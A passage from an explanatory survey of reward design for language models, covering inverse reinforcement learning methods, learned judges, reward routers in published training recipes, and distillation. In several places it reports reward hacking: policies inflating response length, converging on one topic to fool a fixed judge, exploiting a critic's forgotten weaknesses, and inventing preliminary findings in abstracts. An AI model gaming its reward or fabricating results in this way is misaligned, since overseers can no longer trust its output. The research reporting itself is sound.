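| SFT, then RL on the two ratings alone | – | 73.8 |

The restricted reward did better than SFT with few demonstrations and worse with many, as one would expect, because eight features are quick to learn but leave out much of what SFT can learn from 4,000 examples. Without SFT, PARED did no better than training on the average of the two ratings, so much of its gain there probably came from the larger model that supplied them. After SFT, maximising the ratings lowered the win rate while PARED raised it. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that learning how the expert's responses score on each feature works better at that stage than maximising the scores.

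They caution that restricting the reward doesn't prevent over-optimisation, and they found a shortcut involving length in their own experiments. But it is easier to see which feature a policy is exploiting when there are only eight.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation for why reinforcement learning on a learned reward often does better than direct training on the same data. A reward model may need fewer examples to learn to judge than a policy needs to learn to act. In a maze, for example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while following a good path requires knowing the right direction at every junction. Training the policy on that simple reward then rules out many policies that fit the data but would not be the best for any simple reward.

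The explanation holds only if the true reward is simpler than the best policy and the reward model can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If the reward model needs as much data as the policy, learning a reward first has no advantage.

Their experiments used preferences between summaries. They first trained policies directly on the preferences with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They then trained a reward model on the same preferences, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO again to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The policies trained with the reward model won more often, by about 10 to 12 points across different amounts of data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at choosing summaries as models of the same size, which suggests that judging a summary is fairly simple.

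Next, they tested tasks where the advantage should disappear. For two-word summaries, where writing is hardly more complicated than judging, the reward model added at most about one point. It brought no improvement when they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a stored reference. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it could write a high-scoring summary by copying it.

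Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out other causes. Shortening a summary to two words, for example, also leaves less room for compounding errors and fewer summaries to choose from. The experiments also used preferences, which include rejected responses, whereas IRL starts with only good examples and must use the policy's own responses as the contrast. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations and cite other studies with similar results. They also predict that the advantage would disappear with unlimited data, because the policy could then learn every junction directly.

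### What demonstrations can't identify

Even unlimited demonstrations leave some properties of the reward unknown. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify these properties for several models of the expert. If the expert follows a maximum-entropy policy with a known degree of randomness, its behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave the expected reward over random next states the same. In text generation the next state is never random, so shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

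Shaping can change a language model's reward in two ways. One is to add a constant, which can differ between prompts, to the reward of every response. The rewards in the example could equally be 5.74, 4.49 and 3.80 instead of 0.74, −0.51 and −1.20, because the policy depends only on their differences. We can therefore compare rewards only between responses to the same prompt, as with preference scores. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that comparisons between responses to different prompts could determine the differences between these constants, which demonstrations can't do.

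The same total reward can also be divided among tokens in different ways. Suppose the expert's answer consists of two tokens and has a reward of 0.74. The tokens' rewards could be 0.74 and 0, or −5 and 5.74, as long as every continuation of the first token has the same 5 added back. As with other shaped rewards, the split does harm mainly when an algorithm credits each token only with its own reward.

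The inferred rewards also depend on the assumed $\beta$ and on the reference policy. With $\beta=2$ instead of 1, the same choices imply rewards twice as far apart. If $\beta$ stays at 1 but the reference policy chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the inferred rewards are 0.34, −0.22 and −0.92. The reward measures how the expert differs from the reference policy, so it measures quality only if that difference reflects quality.

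An expert who always chooses the best response reveals even less. Skalse and colleagues prove that such behaviour shows only which actions are best, not how much better they are than the others. If the expert always chose A, B might be almost as good or dangerously wrong.

### When the expert makes mistakes

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit any of these models perfectly. Suppose answer C is wrong, and the expert chooses it 10 per cent of the time through carelessness. IRL gives C a reward only 0.69 below B's, because it treats the mistake as a weak preference. A trainer can make the final policy err less often than the expert by using a smaller KL weight for that policy than for inferring the reward. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the policy chooses A 91 per cent of the time, B 7 per cent and C 2 per cent.

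This works only if mistakes are rarer than good answers. If A were the wrong answer, the same change would raise the error rate from 70 to 91 per cent. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so they can't show which adjustment is right. Garg and colleagues also warn that errors in expert data can carry over into what the method learns.

The same problem limits how far a policy can improve on its expert. Suppose the physicians who wrote the demonstrations usually forgot to ask about allergies before recommending aspirin. A policy that always asked would give better advice, but a discriminator could use the question to recognise the policy's responses, and training would lower their reward. A reward based only on broader features, such as whether the advice is safe for the patient, could avoid this if the model rating safety accounts for the risk of an allergic reaction.

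## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models

In December 2024, Zeng and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used IRL in large-scale reinforcement learning of language models. Researchers have since used it to train models on mathematics, medical questions, poems and grant proposals, but most of their policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest policy, in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), had 32 billion parameters and was trained against a 235-billion-parameter judge. None of this work shows that a developer has used IRL to train a leading commercial model.

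### Forerunners in 2024

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, a method in which a model writes its own responses to the prompts in an SFT dataset. Training then makes the dataset's expert responses more probable relative to the model's own, and the updated model writes new responses for the next round. Also in 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn to language models as an alternative to SFT.

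Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator on demonstrations and used it to pick the best of N sampled responses. Wiliński and colleagues explain that a discriminator that compares human and model responses may learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of what makes it good. To avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar trained theirs to distinguish an SFT model's responses from those the same model gave before SFT. They kept this discriminator fixed and left repeated updates of the discriminator and policy to later work.

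### RARO: comparing each answer with the expert's

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, do update both. Their method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. The policy reasons in writing before it answers, but the reward depends only on the answer, so the dataset doesn't have to include any expert reasoning. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question.
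2. For each response, a critic receives the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, with no label on either. It reasons in writing, then picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. If the critic picks the expert's answer, it earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it picks the policy's answer, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. In the mathematics experiments, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6.
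4. The critic also judges pairs containing the policy's answers from earlier in training. These make up half of its training pairs.
5. A GRPO update trains the policy and the critic together, because they are the same language model with different prompts.

The reward for a tie determines how sure the critic should be before it picks an answer. If the critic gives one answer a 52 per cent chance of being the expert's, picking that answer earns 0.52 on average, less than the 0.55 for a tie, but at 70 per cent it should pick the answer. When the two answers are equally good, the critic should call a tie, and the policy then gets a steady 0.6 instead of 1 or 0 at random.

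Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the expert answers are GPT-5's solutions. DeepMath is a large set of mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the expert answers are about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to match each one. The first two columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one:

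| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO against the model's own answers | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer checker as reward | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

Like SPIN, the DPO baseline uses the expert's answers as the preferred examples in each round and new answers from the model as the rejected ones. This training lowered the model's accuracy on DeepMath.

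RARO's lead on Countdown depends on the model having enough tokens to reason. Cai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 33.1 per cent with a limit of 256 tokens, below the SFT model's 40.7 per cent, which stayed the same whatever the limit. The RARO policy trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens reached 61.3 per cent when allowed 4,096 at test time, because it used the extra tokens to test and reject more combinations.

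On DeepMath, the critic has much of the information that an answer checker uses. The expert's answer is the stored final answer, so when the policy gives the same one, the critic cannot tell them apart and should declare a tie. Its task is harder than a checker's only when the answers differ and it must work out which is right. In an experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the critic declared a tie about 70 per cent of the time, but the trained policy solved only 41.3 per cent of the test problems. The critic therefore probably declared many ties when the policy was wrong, which may be one reason why RARO trails the checker.

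The critic can also choose between two of the policy's answers when no expert answer is available. In a knockout tournament among 16 responses, its choices raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. The critic must therefore have learned something about correctness that doesn't depend on access to the expert answer.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

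| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic doesn't reason in writing | 35.9 |
| No answers from earlier in training | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the evidence for sharing one model or allowing ties is weak. The evidence for reusing old answers is stronger. Without them, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the critic eventually output a tie every time. The critic also ended up outputting only ties when it didn't reason in writing.

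RARO needs modestly more computation per step than training with an answer checker. Its steps took 15 per cent longer on Countdown and 32 per cent longer on DeepMath. But it also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its rewards are useful.

### R-AIRL: scoring the reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes R-AIRL, whose critic reads the policy's reasoning, unlike RARO's critic. The demonstrations include reasoning written by people for GSM8K and by language models for MMLU-Pro and MedReason, a set of medical exam questions.

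For each token, the critic estimates the probability $D$ that the text so far belongs to a good solution. The token's reward is

$$r=\log D-\log(1-D),$$

which is about 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9, zero when it is 0.5, and −2.2 when it is 0.1. The researchers compared a *sparse* reward, which uses only the score at the last token, with an *interval* reward that uses every fifteenth token and a *dense* reward that uses all of them.

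Even with the dense reward, training doesn't single out the step that went wrong, because the trainer averages the token rewards over the response and gives every token the same advantage. The comparison is therefore between one score for the finished response and an average of many scores, most of them based on an incomplete response.

On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 85.8 per cent with the sparse reward, 78.8 with the interval reward and 38.4 with the dense reward, compared with 70.1 for SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's instability to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising without any lasting gain in accuracy.

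They tested three models on each of the three datasets. R-AIRL beat SFT in the same seven of the nine settings whether they used the best of the three rewards for each setting or only the sparse reward. It led by about 14 to 16 points in the three GSM8K settings and by at most 2.5 points, about the margin of error, in the other four. The main comparison leaves out the original instruction-tuned models. SFT can make such a model worse, as it did in Cai and colleagues' DeepMath experiment, so a lead over SFT may overstate how much R-AIRL improved the original model.

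### Where R-AIRL uses a standard answer

Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as learning from demonstrations without an external verifier. They train the critic to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors. They group the examples this way because a critic trained simply to separate the expert's solutions from the policy's might learn to recognise the expert's style.

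If the expert's answer to the baker's problem is 24 dollars, every policy solution that ends in 24 counts as good, including the one with two cancelling mistakes. The method compares final answers, as an answer checker does, so this way of labelling works only for tasks where correct solutions end in the same answer, which excludes writing a condolence letter.

Much of the result comes from comparing answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31 per cent when the critic learned only to separate the expert from the policy, and 56 per cent when the labels used the final answers. The correlation between the learned reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the deliberate errors raised it to 0.54.

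A trainer with these answers could reward correct responses directly. Fanconi and colleagues also tried this, and it beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine settings, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. A learned critic is therefore worth building only if it is useful after training, when no stored answer is available.

The critic can be used to choose among several responses. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came in the failed dense run on GSM8K, but it raised accuracy to only 55.7 per cent, well below SFT. In the successful sparse run, selection added 3.0 points.

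The critic can also help locate mistakes. The researchers planted one error in each of several correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in the critic's score from one token to the next. With the best dense critic, this drop fell within one token of the error in 65.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. But the planted errors were changed numbers and operators, the same kinds of error the critic was trained on, so the test is weaker evidence of how well it would find a policy's own mistakes.

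### Other ways to obtain step rewards

Choudhury's 2025 paper on agents also proposes InversePRM, which learns a reward for each action from an expert's demonstrations instead of from the final results of many attempts. He tested this method in ALFWorld too, where a program can check whether the agent has reached its goal.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learn a reward for every token of mathematical and programming solutions. To avoid retraining the policy after every change to the reward, as the IRL gradient requires, they take responses from the current policy and give each a weight proportional to

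$$w(y)=\frac{\exp\big(r(y)\big)}{\pi(y)}.$$

If two responses have the same reward but the current policy generates one of them twice as often, that response gets half the weight each time it appears, so the two count equally overall. For long texts, these weights can be so uneven that a few responses dominate the estimate. If each token of one response is 1 per cent more probable than the corresponding token of another, the whole response is about 20 times as probable after 300 tokens.

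Wu and colleagues tested rePIRL with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on seven benchmarks and report better results than other ways of training PRMs. Their published algorithm takes both expert trajectories and an outcome reward as input, and calculates the weights for responses that this reward marks as wrong, although they say that rePIRL learns from expert trajectories alone. Like R-AIRL, it therefore relies on a way of telling right responses from wrong ones.

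*Generalist Reward Models: Found Inside Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) claims that no separate reward training is needed, because a model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward in its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates token probabilities. The claim depends on the same link between SFT and IRL that Li, Vu and colleagues use to read a reward from an SFT model, so here too any improvement on the original model must come from changing the objective. The reward also reflects whatever the training text made probable, so a common mistake can score higher than a rare correct answer.

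### A judge larger than the policy

Bou and colleagues use a simpler critic than RARO's and call it a judge. The judge receives one answer at a time, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs a single token with no reasoning of its own. The policy's reward is the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set. They train the judge as an ordinary classifier to distinguish reference answers from the policy's current answers, and they train the policy with GRPO.

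Cai and colleagues had found that both judging one answer at a time and leaving out the written reasoning lowered accuracy. But their critic was the same model as the policy, whereas Bou and colleagues use a separate model that can be larger. They tested it on four-digit multiplication, on a version of Countdown in which the model edits a program, and on converting a written description of a molecule into its chemical formula. The figures are percentages of test problems solved:

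| Training | Multiplication | Countdown in code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Answer checker as reward | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Smaller judge | 86.1 (0.6B) | 71.8 (1.7B) | 77.3 (8B) |
| Larger judge | 94.9 (4B) | 87.8 (32B) | 81.6 (32B) |

These are the best results so far for a reward learned from reference answers alone. But Bou and colleagues trained the policies that used a learned judge for longer than those that used the answer checker, because the judge had to learn its task first. And on chemical formulas, plain SFT did much better than any form of reinforcement learning.

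A judge can recognise a correct product without working it out in writing, perhaps because partial checks are enough at first. For example, 1,234 × 5,678 must have seven digits and end in 2. Once the policy's answers pass these checks, the judge can no longer use them to separate the two sets, so further training pushes it towards finer differences. Bou and colleagues propose that training works as a curriculum of this kind. Consistent with this, they found that the judge tended to give higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to the correct value, and that this tendency was stronger in larger judges.

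Graded scores may also explain the judge's advantage over the answer checker on chemical formulas. The policy began with low accuracy, so often every response to a problem was wrong, but the judge could still rank them.

Larger judges make training more expensive, and the policy may gain some of its ability from them. As with the PRMs that were larger than their policies, the results don't show how well the method would work for a developer training the strongest available model.

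### Recognising the expert without judging quality

All these critics learn to tell expert responses from the policy's, which isn't the same as telling good responses from bad ones. Wiliński and colleagues' experiments with PARED, whose critic uses only eight named features, show the difference. On new prompts, the critic for adult readers scored the expert's response above a model's in about 83 per cent of pairs, and the critic for children in about 91 per cent. But when the critics chose the best of 16 responses by the same model, a judge model preferred their choice to a random response in only 58.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. The researchers suggest that the 16 responses were often too similar for selection to help much.

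The features also let them trace a case of reward hacking. In one experiment, they trained a critic once and kept it fixed while the policy learned. The critic scored longer responses higher because the experts' responses had been longer than the original policy's. The policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the experts' responses averaged 532 by the same count. By the end, the critic preferred the expert's response in fewer than 8 per cent of pairs.

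Retraining the critic on the policy's recent responses kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the policy's win rate against the original model from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7 per cent for a fixed critic and 84.6 for an updated one. Removing a misleading feature may therefore be enough if the trainer can identify it in advance. But a language model used as a critic has no such list of features to inspect. Cai and colleagues say that they could not reduce their critic's preferences to a clear rubric, and that it may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

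A fixed language model used as a judge can be exploited in the same way. Bou and colleagues asked a policy to write a believable research abstract. The prompt did not name a subject, but all the reference abstracts were biomedical. For comparison, they trained another policy against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a real abstract alongside each generated one and instructions stating that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but at the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

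When the judge kept learning, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical, and they ended up about as varied as at the start. The updated judge learned the subject from the references and could also learn to reject a topic the policy overused. This supports updating the judge, although classifier labels and a measure of variety don't show whether the abstracts made scientific sense.

### Unstable training and the choice of checkpoint

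Updating the critic can also make training unstable, because the reward keeps changing. In the poetry experiment, the rewards of RARO's policy and critic rose and fell repeatedly. Cai and colleagues compare this to image generators, where a discriminator can focus on temporary flaws in the generator's output. The critic's reward for a tie may have contributed. For poetry, they lowered it to 0.5, the average reward for guessing, so the critic never gained by choosing a tie. They didn't test whether a higher value would have made training steadier.

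Bou and colleagues skip updates to the judge when it becomes too accurate, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. In their largest experiment, they also train it on old responses and calculate rewards with a slowly changing average of its parameters. Its accuracy on new responses still fell and recovered repeatedly. Wiliński and colleagues saw no such instability, perhaps because a critic with eight features has fewer ways to change.

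Because the reward changes during training, it is hard to decide when to stop. If the policy's reward falls, the policy may have become worse, or the critic may have become better at spotting the policy's responses. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of progress. Cai et al. and Fanconi et al. kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, and Bou et al. reported the best test accuracy reached during training on their three checkable tasks. In mathematics, an answer checker can provide this measure, even if it plays no part in the reward. For a task such as writing condolence letters, people or a judge model would have to choose the checkpoint, which brings back some of the evaluation that IRL was meant to avoid.

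### Tests on open-ended tasks

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, where success is easy to measure but IRL is also less necessary. The tests on open-ended writing cover poems, chatbot responses and scientific abstracts.

GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem to the published one in only 25.0 per cent of comparisons, though this is a large improvement on 5.9 per cent for SFT. GPT-5 was the only judge and had also written the prompts, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

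PARED's results for chatbot responses also come from one judge model, and they vary with the policy. After SFT, PARED beat training on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings alone with the Qwen model, but not with a Gemma model. With Gemma, the win rate against the original model was 61.8 per cent for PARED and 75.9 per cent for the ratings alone. Learning how experts balance the two qualities therefore doesn't always work better than maximising them.

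Bou and colleagues used human evaluators for their largest experiment, in which the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles. Evaluators who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract and a generated one and had to identify the generated one. They were wrong in 55 per cent of cases for the trained policy, compared with 44 per cent for the same model before training. The 55 per cent figure has an uncertainty of about 9 points, so the improvement may be small. Five judge models were wrong less often, in about 35 per cent of cases for the trained policy and at most 4 per cent for the model before training.

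This test measures how closely an abstract resembles a real one, not how good it is. Abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash fooled human evaluators less often than those by the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, but they aren't necessarily worse science. The trained policy also learned to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do, but it must have invented them because it was given only the title. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the policy and the judge, so the judge could check an abstract's claims against them.

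## Covering many kinds of task with one reward system

A developer who wants one model to do sums, write letters and give medical advice can organise the rewards in two ways. One is a *router*, which sends each prompt to a suitable reward, such as a checker for sums or a preference model for letters. The other is a single reward model that scores responses to every kind of task. A router can work because the training algorithm needs only a number for each response. Pan and colleagues observe that training on human preferences and training on checked answers differ mainly in what the reward means, not in how the algorithm works.

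### Routers in published recipes

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes how it trained a 196-billion-parameter model for reasoning and agent tasks. Programs check the responses to logic problems, coding tasks and precise instructions. For science and mathematics, a language model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the response with the reference answer. In StepFun's test on an internal model, 450 steps of reinforcement learning with a model-based checker led to results 2.0 per cent better on average than with math-verify, a rule-based checker.

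The language model is also instructed to check the reasoning once the final answer matches, and to reject the response if it finds an error. If it noticed the two cancelling mistakes in the baker's solution, it would give that solution 0 instead of 1. The 2.0 per cent may therefore come partly from stricter grading of the reasoning, not only from recognising right answers in unfamiliar forms.

For open-ended requests, StepFun uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The model writes out its reasoning and then outputs its confidence that the new response is better, which StepFun turns into a Bradley–Terry win rate. Ordinary preference scores have no zero point, but here the reference provides one, because an equally good response gets a win rate of 0.5. StepFun lowers the confidence if a response is too long, and gives no reward to responses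 with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language.

The generative reward model learns from pairs of responses with a known preference, so it can earn a reward by picking the right response for a bad reason. A second model, MetaRM, lowers that reward when it finds faulty reasoning, much as the meta-verifier does for proof grading in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. In a 200-step test, the version with MetaRM did 0.5 to 3 per cent better on every benchmark.

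For research reports, a judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that experts often disagreed with the judge's middle grade, so it converts the three grades into two. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that the most common judging error was giving undeserved credit for partly met criteria.

StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model that also reads images. When the task is to locate an object, a program measures how much the model's box overlaps the correct one, or how far its point is from the correct point. Gpt-oss-120b checks the answers to other visual questions. For open-ended requests, a generative reward model compares each response with one from a more capable model. The model trains on checkable and open-ended tasks in separate stages, with 600 iterations on checkable tasks, then 300 on open-ended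 ones, and finally 500 more on checkable tasks.

In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a search agent at Tencent. They use exact matching when an answer has only one form, and train models to predict whether a response is equivalent to the reference when it has several. They run code against tests, and score responses to search tasks with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences.

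*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses rules or tests to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the usual preference model, which gives a single score, with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores robust and requires few human annotations. However, a policy that judges its own work could learn to make that work easy to pass, as happened with the empty programs in *$V_1$*.

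| Recipe | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | How the rewards come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules, tests, model-based checker | Comparison with a fixed reference; rubrics for reports | Specialist models, then one model trained on their outputs, then more RL |
| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | Geometric measures, model-based checker | Comparison with a stronger model's response | Separate stages |
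| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Exact match, equivalence models, tests | Preference score | RL on search, together with distillation from specialists |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules, tests | Rubrics, judged by the policy | Distillation from specialists |

None of the four accounts of rewards includes a process reward model or inverse reinforcement learning. StepFun's checkers read the reasoning but return one verdict for the whole response.

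*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) separates the rewards further by using five separate training runs on the same base model, one for each dataset. Hidden tests grade one dataset, and a judge model grades the other four against a rubric or an expert answer. Each run trains only its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters, so no update combines two kinds of reward.

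### Prompts that belong in two places

Routing requires deciding which prompts a checker can handle. For the image model, StepFun had gpt-oss-120b verify each candidate prompt four times and kept only those on which all four attempts agreed. For the open-ended set, it looked instead for prompts with no definite answer.

Many requests have one part that a program can check and another that requires judgment. If a teacher asks for the baker's problem to be solved and explained to a nine-year-old, a checker can confirm the answer of 24 dollars but can't tell whether a child would follow the explanation. A preference model can compare explanations but may prefer an appealing one that gives the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues avoid choosing between the two methods by routing each criterion separately instead of the whole prompt, so a program would check the number and a judge would assess the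 explanation. They then have to combine the results into one reward.

### Different scales in one batch

A checker returns 0 or 1, a preference model might return 7.2, and a rubric score might lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a batch contains three prompts with four responses each. The third column subtracts the average of all twelve rewards, which is 2.58, and the last applies GRPO's normalisation to each prompt separately:

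| Prompt and reward | Rewards | Minus the batch average | Normalised within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's problem, checker | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1.58, −1.58, −2.58, −2.58 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Condolence letter, preference score | 7.2, 6.8, 6.4, 6.0 | 4.62, 4.22, 3.82, 3.42 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Chest pain, rubric | 0.71, 0.64, 0.64, 0.57 | −1.87, −1.94, −1.94, −2.01 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

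If rewards were compared with a shared average, training would make every letter more likely, including the worst one, and every solution to the baker's problem less likely, including the right ones. Normalising rewards within each group removes the differences in average and spread.

It also removes information about how much the responses differ. Four letters with scores of 6.61, 6.60, 6.60 and 6.59 are probably equally good, and the differences may be only noise in the reward model. After normalisation, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for the chest-pain responses, where the differences could matter to someone's life.

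As training goes on, checked prompts drop out of the update once the policy always succeeds or always fails on them. A preference model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so the prompts it scores stay in. Suppose a batch has 50 mathematics prompts and 50 writing prompts, and the policy always succeeds or always fails on 40 of the mathematics prompts. The writing prompts, which have the less reliable reward, then make up 50 of the 60 prompts that still affect the policy, even though the developer chose an even mixture.

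StepFun's recipes handle scale differently, by training a second network to predict the reward and using the actual reward minus the predicted reward as the advantage. If the network predicts 0.5, a right answer with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of 0.5, while a letter with a win rate of 0.52 gets only 0.02, so near-ties have little influence. This works only if the rewards share a range, because a raw score of 7.2 would outweigh all the other rewards. One benefit of turning preferences into win rates is that it gives them this shared range.

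Win rates against a reference response distinguish less between responses as the policy improves past the reference. If one response scores 1 above the reference and another equals it, their win rates are 0.73 and 0.50. When the policy has improved so that the two score 4 and 3 above the reference, their win rates are 0.98 and 0.95, and the gap has shrunk from 0.23 to 0.03. Taking the references from a more capable model, as StepFun did for its image model, delays this problem.

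### Adding two rewards for the same response

Normalising each group can't repair a badly weighted sum. Suppose a trainer adds a checker's verdict to a judge's rating from 1 to 10 for the quality of the explanation:

| Response | Answer | Rating | Sum | Sum after normalising each part | Rating ÷ 10, only if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 | 5 | −0.26 | 0.4 |
| B | right | 5 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
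| C | wrong | 8 | 8 | 0.26 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 7 | 7 | −0.37 | 0 |

In the plain sum, both wrong responses score higher than both right ones because the ratings vary over a wider range than the verdicts. GRPO's normalisation keeps that order. Normalising the verdicts and the ratings separately before adding them gives the two equal influence, but the wrong response C still scores higher than the right response A. Only the last column ranks every right response above every wrong one. Yu and colleagues' rule works the same way, giving a response no reward unless it meets all essential criteria.

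A trainer can also change the weights over time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) linearly reduces the weight of a holistic score, one overall rating of the response, over about 800 training steps. In the example, the correct response A scores higher than C only when the rating's weight is below 0.25. If the weight started at 1 and reached 0 at step 800, training would favour C over A for the first 600 steps. A declining weight may still help if the rating gives the policy something to learn from before it can solve the problem, but the starting weight matters a great deal.

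### Replacing mixed training with distillation

DeepSeek used to finish training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with *on-policy distillation*. It first trains a specialist for each domain with rewards suited to it, then trains one student model to match the specialists. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 and GLM-5 also use forms of this method.

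The student writes a response, and the specialist for that domain, called the teacher, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' version, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The formula has the same form as the token rewards of an implicit PRM, so training raises a token's probability if the teacher was more likely than the student to write it. The student gets a separate signal for every token, so this is the closest thing to a process reward in these recipes. It also avoids the problem of different reward scales among the distilled domains, because every teacher's signal is a ratio of probabilities, whatever reward trained the teacher.

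Chen, Liu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on everything at once. They first trained Tencent's Hunyuan3 model on search tasks alone, which improved search but lowered most other scores. In the second stage they continued the search training and added mathematics, code, logic and science, either through GRPO or through distillation. The figures are percentages on five of their 18 general benchmarks:

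| Benchmark | Before training | Search only | Mixed GRPO | One general teacher | Four specialist teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench v2 (code) | 68.9 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 62.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| IMO AnswerBench (mathematics) | 50.8 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| BBEH Mini (logic) | 40.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 39.6 | 47.9 |

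The version with four teachers beat mixed GRPO on 16 of the 18 benchmarks and tied on one. Mixed GRPO left the model below its starting score on 12 of the benchmarks, even though it trained the model directly on those subjects. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the detailed signal that distillation provides for each token.

Incompatible scales can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. The single general teacher also did worse than the four specialists on 16 benchmarks, even though its four subjects all have answers that a program or an equivalence model can check. Training on several subjects at once therefore seems to hurt performance even when the rewards are of the same kind. But the specialists were each trained with reinforcement learning before distillation began, so the four-teacher version had more training in total. The comparison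 of mixed GRPO with distillation also covers only general benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether mixed training was worse at search.

Distillation doesn't extend rewards to new kinds of task. Each specialist model still needs its own reward, and one trained to write condolence letters would need a preference model or a rubric, with the usual weaknesses.

### One model for every task

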